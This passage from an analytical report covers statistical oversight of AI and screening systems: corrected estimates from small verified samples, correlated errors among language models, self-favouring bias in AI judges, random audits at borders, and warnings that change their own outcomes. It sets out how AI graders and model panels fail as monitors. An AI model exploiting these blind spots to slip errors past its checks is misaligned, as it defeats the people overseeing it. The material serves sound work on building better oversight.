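When searches find the same threats more often than independent searches would, the estimated total is too low. In intelligence work, this error is more likely than an overestimate. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes a medical equivalent in which the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis are often the people who report it to the other registers. Analysts create the same kind of overlap when they share tips or when their reports repeat one source.

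The searches can also be dependent even if the searchers have no contact, because some threats are easier to find than others. Suppose that, besides the 100 threats in the original example, 40 more use a method that neither search can detect. The counts are still 60, 50 and 30, and the estimate is still 100, but the searches have missed 60 threats instead of 20.

Analysts can't tell from two searches alone whether the searches are independent, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out. A third search lets them estimate some of the dependence. With three counts, *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* could choose between eight models of how the counts were related. But a third search won't reveal threats that none of the three can find. An audit of randomly chosen cases is independent of the other search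 by design, provided its inspectors can recognise a threat when they examine one.

### What 200 verified cases can buy

An overseer with a few verified cases doesn't have to assume independence. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many AI labels with a small verified sample. The AI labels give a first estimate, and the verified cases show how far to correct it:

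estimate = average AI label on all N cases − average of (AI label − true answer) on the n verified cases

The 95 per cent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(V₁/n + V₂/N), where V₁ is the variance of the AI's errors (label minus true answer) and V₂ is the variance of its labels. Since N is usually very large, the interval's width depends mostly on the AI's errors in the verified cases.

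Suppose an AI system flags 4,800 of 20,000 ships as smugglers, or 24 per cent. Inspectors search 200 ships picked at random. The system had flagged 50 of these, 14 of them wrongly, and had missed 6 smugglers. In this sample, it therefore overstates the smuggling rate by (14 − 6)/200 = 4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for all ships is 20 per cent. The variance of the system's errors in the sample (V₁) is 0.098, and the variance of its flags across all ships (V₂) is 0.182. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.098/200 + 0.182/20,000) = 0.044, so the interval runs from 15.6 to 24.4 per cent.

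Without the AI labels, the 42 smugglers among the 200 ships would give an estimate of 21 per cent, plus or minus 5.6 points. How much the AI labels help depends on how accurate they are. This table assumes a true rate of 20 per cent, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms.

| Method, with 200 verified cases | Margin, in percentage points | Verified cases needed for the same margin without AI |
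|---|---|---|
| Verified cases only | 5.5 | 200 |
| With AI labels, 5% wrong | 3.1 | about 620 |
| With AI labels, 10% wrong | 4.4 | about 315 |
| With AI labels, 20% wrong | 6.2 | about 160 |

In the last row, using the AI makes the estimate less precise. A later version of the method, PPI++, reduces this problem by giving weak labels less weight, but it has to estimate the right weight from the same few verified cases. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that PPI++ can still be worse than ignoring the AI. For data that follow a normal curve, it does better only if the correlation between AI labels and true answers exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of verified cases. This threshold is 0.07 for 200 verified cases and 0.24 for 20. Mani and colleagues also found that intervals tend to be too narrow if the same cases set the weight and produce the estimate.

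A stricter limit applies when one AI model grades another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that a grader no more capable than the model it grades can't reduce the number of verified answers needed by more than half. A service therefore can't avoid most of the checking by using an equally capable model as the grader.

The verified cases must be a random sample of all the cases whose error rate is being estimated, not just ships that looked suspicious. Even a random sample of 200 will probably contain none of the rarest threats, so the overseer will learn almost nothing about how often the AI misses them. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports that, on one set of rare events, confidence intervals from a related method contained the true value far less often than they should have.

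Overseers can also go wrong by reusing an old correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a formula that corrects a raw flag rate using the grader's sensitivity (its hit rate) and specificity (the share of harmless cases it clears):

corrected rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the smuggling example, sensitivity is 36/42 and specificity is 144/158, which gives a corrected rate of 19.7 per cent. Each system tested needs its own verified cases for measuring these two rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing the rates from one test in later ones is risky. The formula's denominator would be 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. When the model Mistral Large graded biology answers, the denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's.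 In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models gave high confidence that the worse one was better.

### How much agreement is worth

When systems tend to make the same errors, their agreement can be almost no evidence that they are right. If two systems each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of cases. The table compares this with two equally accurate systems that are both wrong in 15 per cent of cases.

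| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 75% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 15% |
| They disagree | 32% | 10% |
| Right when they agree | 64/68 = 94% | 75/90 = 83% |

The systems with shared errors agree in 90 per cent of cases instead of 68, so they look more reliable. But when they agree, the chance that their answer is right rises only from 80 to 83 per cent.

These percentages are averages over all cases, and agreement that a rare threat is present is much weaker evidence. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries weapons parts, and each system correctly classifies 80 per cent of the ships that carry them and 80 per cent of those that don't. Even if the systems' errors are independent, only about one in 600 ships that both flag would be carrying weapons parts.

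Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the joint rate is:

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The same formula works for the errors in the table. With two error rates of 0.20 and a correlation of 0.69, the joint error rate is 0.04 + 0.69 × 0.16 = 0.15. Reducing the correlation lowers this rate, but switching to a more independent partner may not lower it if that partner makes more mistakes.

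### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

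The overlap was larger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote count does not show which one.

Voting among models cannot help when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 per cent. A calculation based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only 2.3 per cent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent, but even the lower end is above the prediction. An overseer who measures only pairs may therefore underestimate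 how often every model on a panel fails together.

Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more similar. Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 72.0 per cent for a simple majority vote.

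Groups of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three such datasets. That comparison favours people, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed.

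Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 overstates how much the models share mistakes, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always said 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

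Changing vendors may reduce shared errors less than buyers expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models by using simple classifiers to read judgements from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

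Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the truth. An overseer gives both models two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "The ship sailed before 3 May" and "The ship sailed on or after 3 May". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. Suppose both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The overseer can detect those 6 shared errors. In the other 4, both models reject the true statement, so the overseer can't distinguish their answers from correct ones.

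None of these studies used intelligence files. Classified material might produce more varied errors, because models haven't all trained on the same public discussion of it.

### Why AI graders favour familiar answers

Shared errors also bias grading when the judge is a model. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. It also understates the accuracy of stronger models, because it marks their right answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself.

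A model that gives its own reports high marks may simply write better reports. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing a judge's scores for its own and other models' answers can suggest bias where there is none, unless researchers account for the quality of the answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing how different judges rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges did, even when it wasn't told who had written them. Showing the names reduced the bias by about 8 per cent, so hiding them does little to prevent it. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), earlier studies found that judges also prefer models from their own family.

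In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the test by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared list. In blind tests, the judges did not favour their own selections. When the researchers added labels, the judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true.

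The two results are compatible if judges respond to familiar prose as well as to names. An overseer could therefore hide the names and have the grader check a plain list of claims instead of the finished report. That might remove some of the bias, but a grader would still accept errors it would have made itself.

### When a second opinion adds real evidence

An overseer can measure the value of a second opinion by taking verified cases that the first system got wrong and counting how often the second system is wrong too. For the two systems that are each right 80 per cent of the time, the second is wrong in 20 per cent of these cases with independent errors and 75 per cent with shared errors. About 40 of the first system's mistakes would be enough to tell these apart.

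The odds that the first system is right start at 4 to 1. If the two systems' errors are independent, the second agrees with the first in 80 per cent of cases where the first is right and 20 per cent of cases where the first is wrong, so agreement multiplies the odds by 4 (0.80/0.20), to 16 to 1. If the systems share errors, the rates are 94 and 75 per cent, and agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.25, to 5 to 1.

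Asking the same model again can catch random slips, but the model will usually repeat any mistake that comes from its training. A second vendor's model adds evidence if it is reasonably accurate and fails on different cases, but coming from a different vendor doesn't establish either. The second model may be more useful for choosing which cases people should examine, because when two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. In the example, disagreements would expose 80 per cent of the first model's mistakes if the two models' errors were independent, but only 25 per cent if the models shared errors.

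A human analyst is likely to add more, but only if they reach a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, because someone who starts from the AI's draft may adopt its mistakes. Spiro looked for this among forecasters on Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch and found no clear effect, but the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Those forecasters were also unusually skilled, and may have been less inclined than a busy analyst to accept an AI's answer.

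Even a careful analyst who works alone can't correct a mistake in the file itself, such as a forged manifest. Weighing the containers could show that they are too heavy for the pump parts listed, but another reading of the manifest could not.

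## How to find the threats the system missed

Weighing a container can expose a forged manifest, but inspectors usually weigh only the containers they already suspect. This creates a problem known as selective labels, in which outcomes are recorded mainly for the cases that were checked. The files therefore contain the system's correct and false alarms but almost none of its misses, so the system looks better than it is. If it flagged every smuggler in the files, its detection rate appears to be 100 per cent, even if other smugglers were never caught.

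The name comes from *The selective labels problem*, a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the common example of bail. Courts want to predict which defendants would fail to appear for trial, but they can observe this only for the defendants a judge released.

### What an audit of cleared cases adds

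Suppose a customs service handles 10,000 shipments. Its system picks 1,000 for inspection, and officers find 300 violations. The service knows that 30 per cent of its inspections find a violation, but not what share of all violations it caught. To estimate that share, it picks 500 of the 9,000 cleared shipments at random and searches them just as thoroughly. This audit finds 15 violations, a rate of 3 per cent.

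missed violations ≈ 9,000 × 15/500 = 270

detection rate ≈ 300/(300 + 270) = 53%

Because the audit found only 15 violations, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide. The system could have missed anywhere from about 150 to 440 violations, which puts its detection rate between about 40 and 67 per cent.

The system is good at choosing what to inspect, since a flagged shipment is ten times as likely to contain a violation as a cleared one. It still misses nearly half of all violations, because cleared shipments outnumber flagged ones nine to one.

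### The same bias in medical tests

The service could still get the wrong answer by pooling its results. Officers have now searched 1,500 shipments and found 315 violations, 300 of them in shipments the system had flagged. An analyst who looked only at searched shipments would get the figures in the middle column.

| | Searched shipments only | All 10,000 shipments (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Violations the system flagged | 300 of 315 = 95% | 300 of 570 = 53% |
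| Clean shipments the system cleared | 485 of 1,185 = 41% | 8,730 of 9,430 = 93% |

Doctors call this verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes both errors in the table, warning that when only patients with a positive result get the definitive test, sensitivity comes out too high and specificity too low. Blood tests for prostate cancer are a typical case. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's level of a certain protein is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so they know little about cancer in men below that level.

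Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how the method uses the rate of disease among verified patients to estimate how many unverified patients have the disease. The right-hand column shows the same calculation for customs, with the 3 per cent rate from the audit applied to the 8,500 shipments nobody opened.

Researchers often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found unrecognised verification bias in 26 per cent of them. Another review found the bias in 54 per cent of 112 studies in major journals.

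The correction becomes unreliable when the verified cases include few misses, according to simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. If the customs audit had found 1 violation instead of 15, the service would estimate that it had missed 18, but the true number could be from 1 to about 100.

### How to weight cases by their chance of inspection

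In many audits, some cases have a higher chance of inspection than others. A general formula allows for this:

estimated total = sum of 1/π over all the violations found

Here π is the probability that inspectors would examine that case. Officers opened every flagged shipment, so π is 1 and each violation counts once. A cleared shipment had a 500/9,000, or 1 in 18, chance of being examined, so each violation found in the audit counts as 18. The total is 300 × 1 + 15 × 18 = 570, as before.

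The formula works only if every case had some chance of inspection. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because cases that look obviously safe to people never enter the data. For example, if officers never open diplomatic bags, no weighting of other searches will reveal what the bags contain.

The service must also know each shipment's chance of inspection, which is difficult if officers follow hunches. Suppose 1,000 shipments look identical in the database. Officers open 200 of them because of a fresh weld or a nervous driver, and 40 contain violations. The other 800 look ordinary, and 16 contain violations. An analyst who sees only the database might assume that each of the 1,000 had the same 1 in 5 chance of inspection. The formula would then give 40 × 5 = 200 violations, when there are 56.

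*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range for an algorithm's performance when decision-makers see information that the database doesn't record. Getting a single figure requires assuming that the recorded information accounts for who was selected, and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. An audit that selects cases by lottery satisfies both assumptions by design, because the service sets the probabilities.

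### Why small audits say little about rare threats

In this example, a system screens one million people, of whom 100 are real threats. It detects 80 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Threats | Harmless people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Cleared | 20 | 998,900 | 998,920 |

Only 80 of the 1,080 alarms are real, or 7 per cent, although the system is right about 99.9 per cent of harmless people. The share is low because of the base rate. There are about 10,000 harmless people for every threat, so even a tiny error rate produces many more false alarms than real ones.

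The service now examines 1,000 cleared people at random and finds no threats. That result is almost certain, since only about one cleared person in 50,000 is a threat. But if 0.3 per cent of cleared people were threats, the chance of finding none among 1,000 would still be 0.997^1,000, or about 5 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the service can therefore rule out only rates above 0.3 per cent. Among 998,920 cleared people, that rate would mean about 3,000 missed threats, far more than the actual 20. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate after n random checks that find nothing is about 3/n.

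| Cleared people examined, none a threat | Most threats missed, at 95% confidence | Lowest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | about 300 | 21% |
| 100,000 | about 28 | 74% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one of the 20 missed threats, the service would have to examine about 139,000 people.

### How to aim an audit at uncertain cases

An audit can find more missed threats if it concentrates on people the system nearly flagged. Suppose 10,000 of the people the system cleared scored just below the threshold, and 15 of the 20 missed threats are among them. If the service examines 2,000 of them at random, it has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one threat. Spreading the same 2,000 examinations over everyone the system cleared would give it a 4 per cent chance. The concentrated audit would find 3 threats on average. Because it examines one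 in five people in the group, each threat found represents 5, which gives the correct total of 15 for that group.

If the service examined only the people with the highest risk scores, it would learn nothing about the other 988,920. An adversary who has learned what the system looks for will try to get a low score. The service should therefore reserve some examinations for people with low scores, even though these will rarely find anything.

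Fraud researchers face the same choice. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) contrasts investigating the most suspicious cases with investigating those that would teach the model most. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes several ways to use part of a checking budget for learning, including one that mostly picks payments the model is unsure about and occasionally picks one at random. It calls purely random checks sub-optimal because they may go to payments the model is already confident about. That objection is fair if the aim is to train the model with few checks, but to find out what the model misses, an overseer most needs to test the cases it confidently cleared.

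*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong lessons about what fraud looks like. It proposes choosing claims with a probability proportional to the model's estimate, so that a claim rated 20 per cent likely to be fraudulent is twice as likely to be picked as one rated 10 per cent. Since the selection probabilities are known, an overseer can estimate total fraud by weighting each fraud found by the inverse of its probability. But claims that were very unlikely to be picked get enormous weights. One fraud found in a claim with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection would add 1,000 frauds to the estimate.

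### Random examinations at US borders

The US Customs Service began randomly examining travellers in 1995, in a programme called COMPEX. Officers pick some of the travellers whom the routine check would have let through and examine them thoroughly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme shortly before the September 2001 attacks.

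According to GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001), Customs estimated that in fiscal year 2000 it caught 15.3 per cent of serious violations at land crossings and 20.4 per cent at airports. It also estimated that its targeted airport inspections were 15.6 times more effective than random ones. If that means violations found per inspection, the airport figures are consistent with officers thoroughly examining about 1.6 per cent of passengers. By these estimates, Customs chose whom to search much better than chance but still missed about four in five serious violations.

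GAO doubted these estimates because officers had not followed the rules for random selection. One inspector at Los Angeles airport watched two lines of passengers and always chose from the same one. At the San Ysidro crossing near San Diego, the programme left out pedestrians and bus passengers, about a third of all travellers. GAO's staff also saw officers give a selected vehicle only a brief look. Superficial examinations make the estimated number of misses too low, so this flaw alone would mean that the true detection rates were even lower than estimated.

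The immigration service ran a similar but much smaller programme, examining at most five travellers a day at each port. It estimated that in 2000 it had stopped 20.3 per cent of inadmissible travellers at 11 land crossings and 42.4 per cent at 11 airports. In 2007, GAO reported that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the successor agency, had turned away more than 200,000 people in the previous fiscal year and estimated that several thousand violators had got in. That implies a detection rate above 95 per cent, so either border checks improved enormously in six years or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

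By the 2012 fiscal year, COMPEX was carrying out more than 640,000 random examinations a year, 184,000 of air passengers and 456,000 of vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Border Security* (2014). A computer chose the vehicles, but managers and senior officers chose the air passengers by hand, which may have biased the sample. An audit like this also can't count violations that its own examinations miss. COMPEX officers did not systematically take fingerprints, and the programme was not designed to catch people travelling on forged or borrowed documents.

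CBP publishes the programme's compliance rate but keeps secret the interception rate, which is the share of major violations that officers catch. GAO's *Land Ports of Entry* (2019) shows that more than 99 per cent of private vehicles complied with the law in each year from 2015 to 2018. The compliance rate reveals little about how well officers detect violations, because if one vehicle in 200 broke the law and officers caught none, compliance would still be 99.5 per cent. GAO also found that CBP had set its target for the interception rate below the rate it had already reported.

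CBP suspended COMPEX at land crossings in March 2020, when the pandemic reduced travel, and scaled back the examinations at airports. According to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the programme was still suspended in February 2024 while officials reviewed its methods. Even before the suspension, it had found too few unlawful entries to estimate the total. CBP said it could not take larger samples without delaying legitimate trade and travel.

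### Random checks in customs, tax and payments

Many customs services inspect a small random sample of imports to learn about new kinds of fraud. Experiments with several years of import records from three countries support the practice. Inspecting the most suspicious goods first brings in the most extra duty immediately, but the fraud-detection system also needs some less obvious cases to learn from as trade patterns change.

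People can also rig a random selection. In Madagascar, researchers searched customs data from 2015 to 2018 for brokers whose declarations went to a particular inspector much more often than random assignment would explain. An overseer can run the same check on any random audit.

Tax authorities audit random returns for a similar reason. The US Internal Revenue Service does so in its National Research Program, because audits of suspicious returns alone can't show how much tax everyone else fails to pay.

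Payment companies have the opposite gap in their knowledge. If a company approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder usually complains, but if it blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the customer was honest. Some companies therefore approve a small random share of the payments they would normally block. In an invented example, a company approves a random 200 of the 10,000 payments it would normally block, and 120 turn out to be fraudulent. Each of the 200 represents 50 payments, so about 6,000 of the 10,000 were fraudulent and about 4,000 came from honest customers. If the average payment is €40, the 120 fraudulent payments cost the company €4,800.

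### The cost to innocent people and the danger of letting threats through

Random audits mostly affect people who have done nothing wrong. In the example of one million people, examining 139,000 of those the system had cleared would find about 3 threats on average. The audits also fall more heavily on people who cross borders often. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013), which works out efficient ways to search for rare items, concludes for one model that frequent travellers should have a lower chance of inspection each time they come to an inspector's attention.

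Doctors have similar reservations, since the definitive test may be too invasive for healthy people. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, doctors watched for later signs of a clot. An intelligence service can likewise follow up people it cleared by looking for later arrests or for their names in captured documents. This is less intrusive than a search but less reliable, because a careful plotter may never be arrested or named.

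Searching people the system has cleared does not let any threat through, although it takes officers away from more promising searches. Deliberately ignoring an alarm to see what happens is dangerous. A payment company can accept that risk because it knows the most it can lose, but a service that let a suspected bomber board a train could not limit the harm. The service can usually learn more safely by investigating the suspect.

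### What evidence remains when experiments are impermissible

No experiment of this kind is permissible in lethal targeting. An army can't strike people at random to find out who they were, or decide at random whether to stop an imminent attack. It can randomly select past strikes to investigate in full, but that would measure only false alarms, and investigators often can't identify the dead.

Investigating names before anyone acts on them would give better evidence. In an invented example, a system names 1,000 men as fighters. Commanders act on 200 of the names, and investigators later establish that 90 of the dead were fighters and 30 were civilians, but can't identify the other 80. Without further assumptions, the system could have been right about as few as 9 per cent of the 1,000, if the other 880 men are all civilians, or as many as 97 per cent, if they are all fighters.

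Now suppose an independent team first investigates 100 of the 1,000 names, chosen at random, without using force. It confirms that 60 are fighters, finds that 20 are not, and can't settle the rest. That narrows the estimated share of fighters on the list to between 60 and 80 per cent, with some added uncertainty because the team checked only 100 names. To learn about missed fighters, the team would have to investigate people the system had not named, which would mean spying on many civilians.

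An overseer can also compare decision-makers who differ in strictness, as Lakkaraju and colleagues did with judges. Suppose a customs office assigns shipments to officers at random. One officer opens 10 per cent of shipments and finds 30 violations per 1,000 handled, while another opens 30 per cent and finds 45. The first officer probably misses at least 15 violations per 1,000 shipments, and so detects at most 67 per cent of violations. This method needs no new experiment, but it can't count violations that both officers miss. In targeting, an overseer could use it to compare teams that demand different amounts of investigation before they accept a name.

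Evaluators can also use the planted items and closed files described earlier, or make estimates from overlapping searches. All of these methods give weaker evidence about missed threats than a random audit.

Statistical models can fill the gap only by making assumptions, which sometimes produce implausible results. CBP can't audit a random sample of the people who get through between official crossings on the border with Mexico, so DHS used a model to estimate how many entered unlawfully there. For 2018 and 2019, the estimate was slightly lower than the number of people agents had seen or traced getting away. The calculation therefore gave a detection rate of 100 per cent, which DHS did not believe. In June 2026, GAO's *Border Security Metrics* examined a newer CBP model and found that known data could not fully validate its estimate of undetected entries, a limitation it shares with the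 older model.

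## How to judge a warning when someone acted on it

A random audit can find threats that a system missed, but it can't show whether a warning was right once someone has acted on it. In the earlier example of the railway station, police responded and no attack came, which left the warning's accuracy in doubt. The Defense Post describes the same problem with a tip about an attack on a concert, and *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, describes it with terror alerts before public holidays.

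In the warning paradox, a warning looks like a false alarm if it leads to successful prevention, and looks correct if it provokes the adversary. The Cipher Brief uses the term for a different problem, in which governments respond too weakly to a correct warning, as they did before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That warning was easy to check afterwards because the response did not stop the invasion.

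### How a forecast can change its own outcome

The term "performative prediction", for a prediction that influences its own outcome, comes from a 2020 paper of that name by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. Some of these predictions are self-defeating, like the station warning if the police deter the attack. Others are self-fulfilling. For example, a service warns that a neighbouring state is about to attack, and the government mobilises its reserves. The neighbour had no such plan, but it now expects an attack and strikes first. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) explains that medicine has both kinds. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, follow-up care may prevent it. Doctors may also withdraw treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, and the patient then dies.

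The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, also titled *Performative Prediction*. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast.

In an invented example, an intelligence service publishes the probability of an attack on a station, p, and police send more officers when p is higher. The real chance of an attack is then 0.60 − 0.50p. If the service publishes 0.60, the chance falls to 0.30, and the forecast looks far too high. If it publishes 0.40, the chance is 0.40 and the forecast is accurate, but an attack is more likely than after the inaccurate forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that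 accurate prediction is always possible in such settings, but also shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

To judge the warning itself, an overseer needs to know the counterfactual outcome, or what would have happened if nobody had acted. In this example, the chance of an attack without police is 0.60, but nobody can observe it while police respond to the forecasts.

### What 100 warnings can show

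In another invented example, a system issues 100 warnings of an attack. Attacks follow 4 of the 80 warnings that officials act on and 8 of the 20 that they don't. The raw hit rate is 12 per cent, which makes the system look poor, but the rate is 40 per cent among the warnings that officials did not act on.

The true rate without action would be 40 per cent only if the 80 warnings were as dangerous, on average, as the other 20. Officials probably acted on the gravest warnings first, so the true rate is probably higher. How much the counts can show depends on what the overseer is willing to assume:

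| Assumption about the 80 warnings | Attacks if nobody had acted on any of the 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 to 88 |
| Action never causes an attack | 12 to 88 |
| Action never causes an attack, and the 80 were at least as dangerous as the 20 | 40 to 88 |
| The 80 were exactly as dangerous as the 20 | 40 |

The 40 per cent also comes from only 20 warnings, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 64 per cent.

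An overseer can do better by comparing warnings of similar gravity. Suppose officials had graded 64 of the warnings "urgent" and 36 "routine". They left 4 urgent warnings unanswered, of which 3 were followed by attacks, and 16 routine ones, of which 5 were. Applying each rate to all the warnings of its grade gives 64 × 3/4 + 36 × 5/16 ≈ 59 attacks. This estimate depends heavily on the 4 urgent warnings. If 2 of them had been followed by attacks instead of 3, the estimate would be 43.

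The calculation assumes that, within each grade, the decision to act had nothing to do with the danger. That fails if officials knew something that the grade didn't record. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, offer a weaker assumption for hospitals, where untreated patients are mostly those at low risk. If the difference between untreated patients and all patients stays constant over time, a change in the model's accuracy can still be detected from the untreated ones. For example, attacks might follow 10 per cent of the unanswered warnings rated 0.4 in one year and 25 per cent in the next. Neither figure is the true rate for all warnings rated 0.4, but if officials chose which warnings to act on in the same way in both years, that rate has risen by about 15 points. If they came to trust the system more and acted on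 more of its warnings, the comparison would be misleading.

### How to compare officers who act at different thresholds

The earlier comparison of strict and lenient customs officers also works for duty officers who receive warnings by rota. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) describes how economists use the method to study patent examiners, for example.

| For every 100 warnings | Cautious officer | Sceptical officer | Difference |
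|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Attacks after action | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Left unanswered | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Attacks after no action | 2 | 12 | 10 |

The officers would handle 30 of every 100 warnings differently. About 10 of those 30 lead to attacks if no one acts, and about 1 does if someone acts. The overseer can therefore estimate that the system is right about 33 per cent of these borderline warnings, and that acting on all 30 prevents about 9 attacks. The table can't show how often the system is right about the 60 gravest warnings, because both officers act on them.

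The estimate assumes that the rota is independent of the danger, which would be false if supervisors sent the worst cases to the cautious officer. It also assumes that the officers affect the outcome only by deciding whether to act. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) describes this second assumption as less credible than random assignment, and it would fail here if the cautious officer also sent twice as many police.

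Finally, the cautious officer must act on every warning the sceptical one would. *Rejoinder of "Instrumental Variables"* (2014) objects that decision-makers can differ in preferences as well as strictness. For instance, the sceptical officer might take every threat to aircraft seriously, while the cautious one cares more about trains.

If a fixed score triggers the response, an overseer can compare warnings just above the threshold with those just below it. Suppose officials act on scores of 0.50 or more, and attacks follow 12 of 40 warnings scored 0.48 or 0.49. That is a rate of 30%, where the system predicted nearly even odds, so it overstates the danger at that level. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this comparison to models that developers keep updating. The comparison depends on the assumption that nobody can push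 a case across the threshold, as an analyst might by rounding 0.49 up to get a police response.

### How to use delays and staged introduction

Weather can delay or prevent a response, however serious the danger. Mahmood and Jetter (2023), in *Gone with the wind*, used this to study 420 US drone strikes in Pakistan between 2006 and 2016. They found that the strikes encouraged terrorism over the following days and weeks, causing up to 19 per cent of all terrorist attacks in the country during those years. If that is right, a forecast of more violence from a militant group could come true partly because it prompted a strike. However, some other studies find that the strikes reduced militant violence.

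The method relies on the United States having carried out fewer strikes on windy days. *Killing to Multiply?*, from the Lahore research centre MHRC, explains that strikes and terrorism can't affect the wind. The method also requires that the wind affect terrorism only through the strikes. This assumption is more plausible because the wind was measured at Miran Shah, near where the strikes were concentrated, while terrorists could attack anywhere in the country. Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, reproduced all the results, which supports the calculations but can't rule out some other effect of the wind on terrorism.

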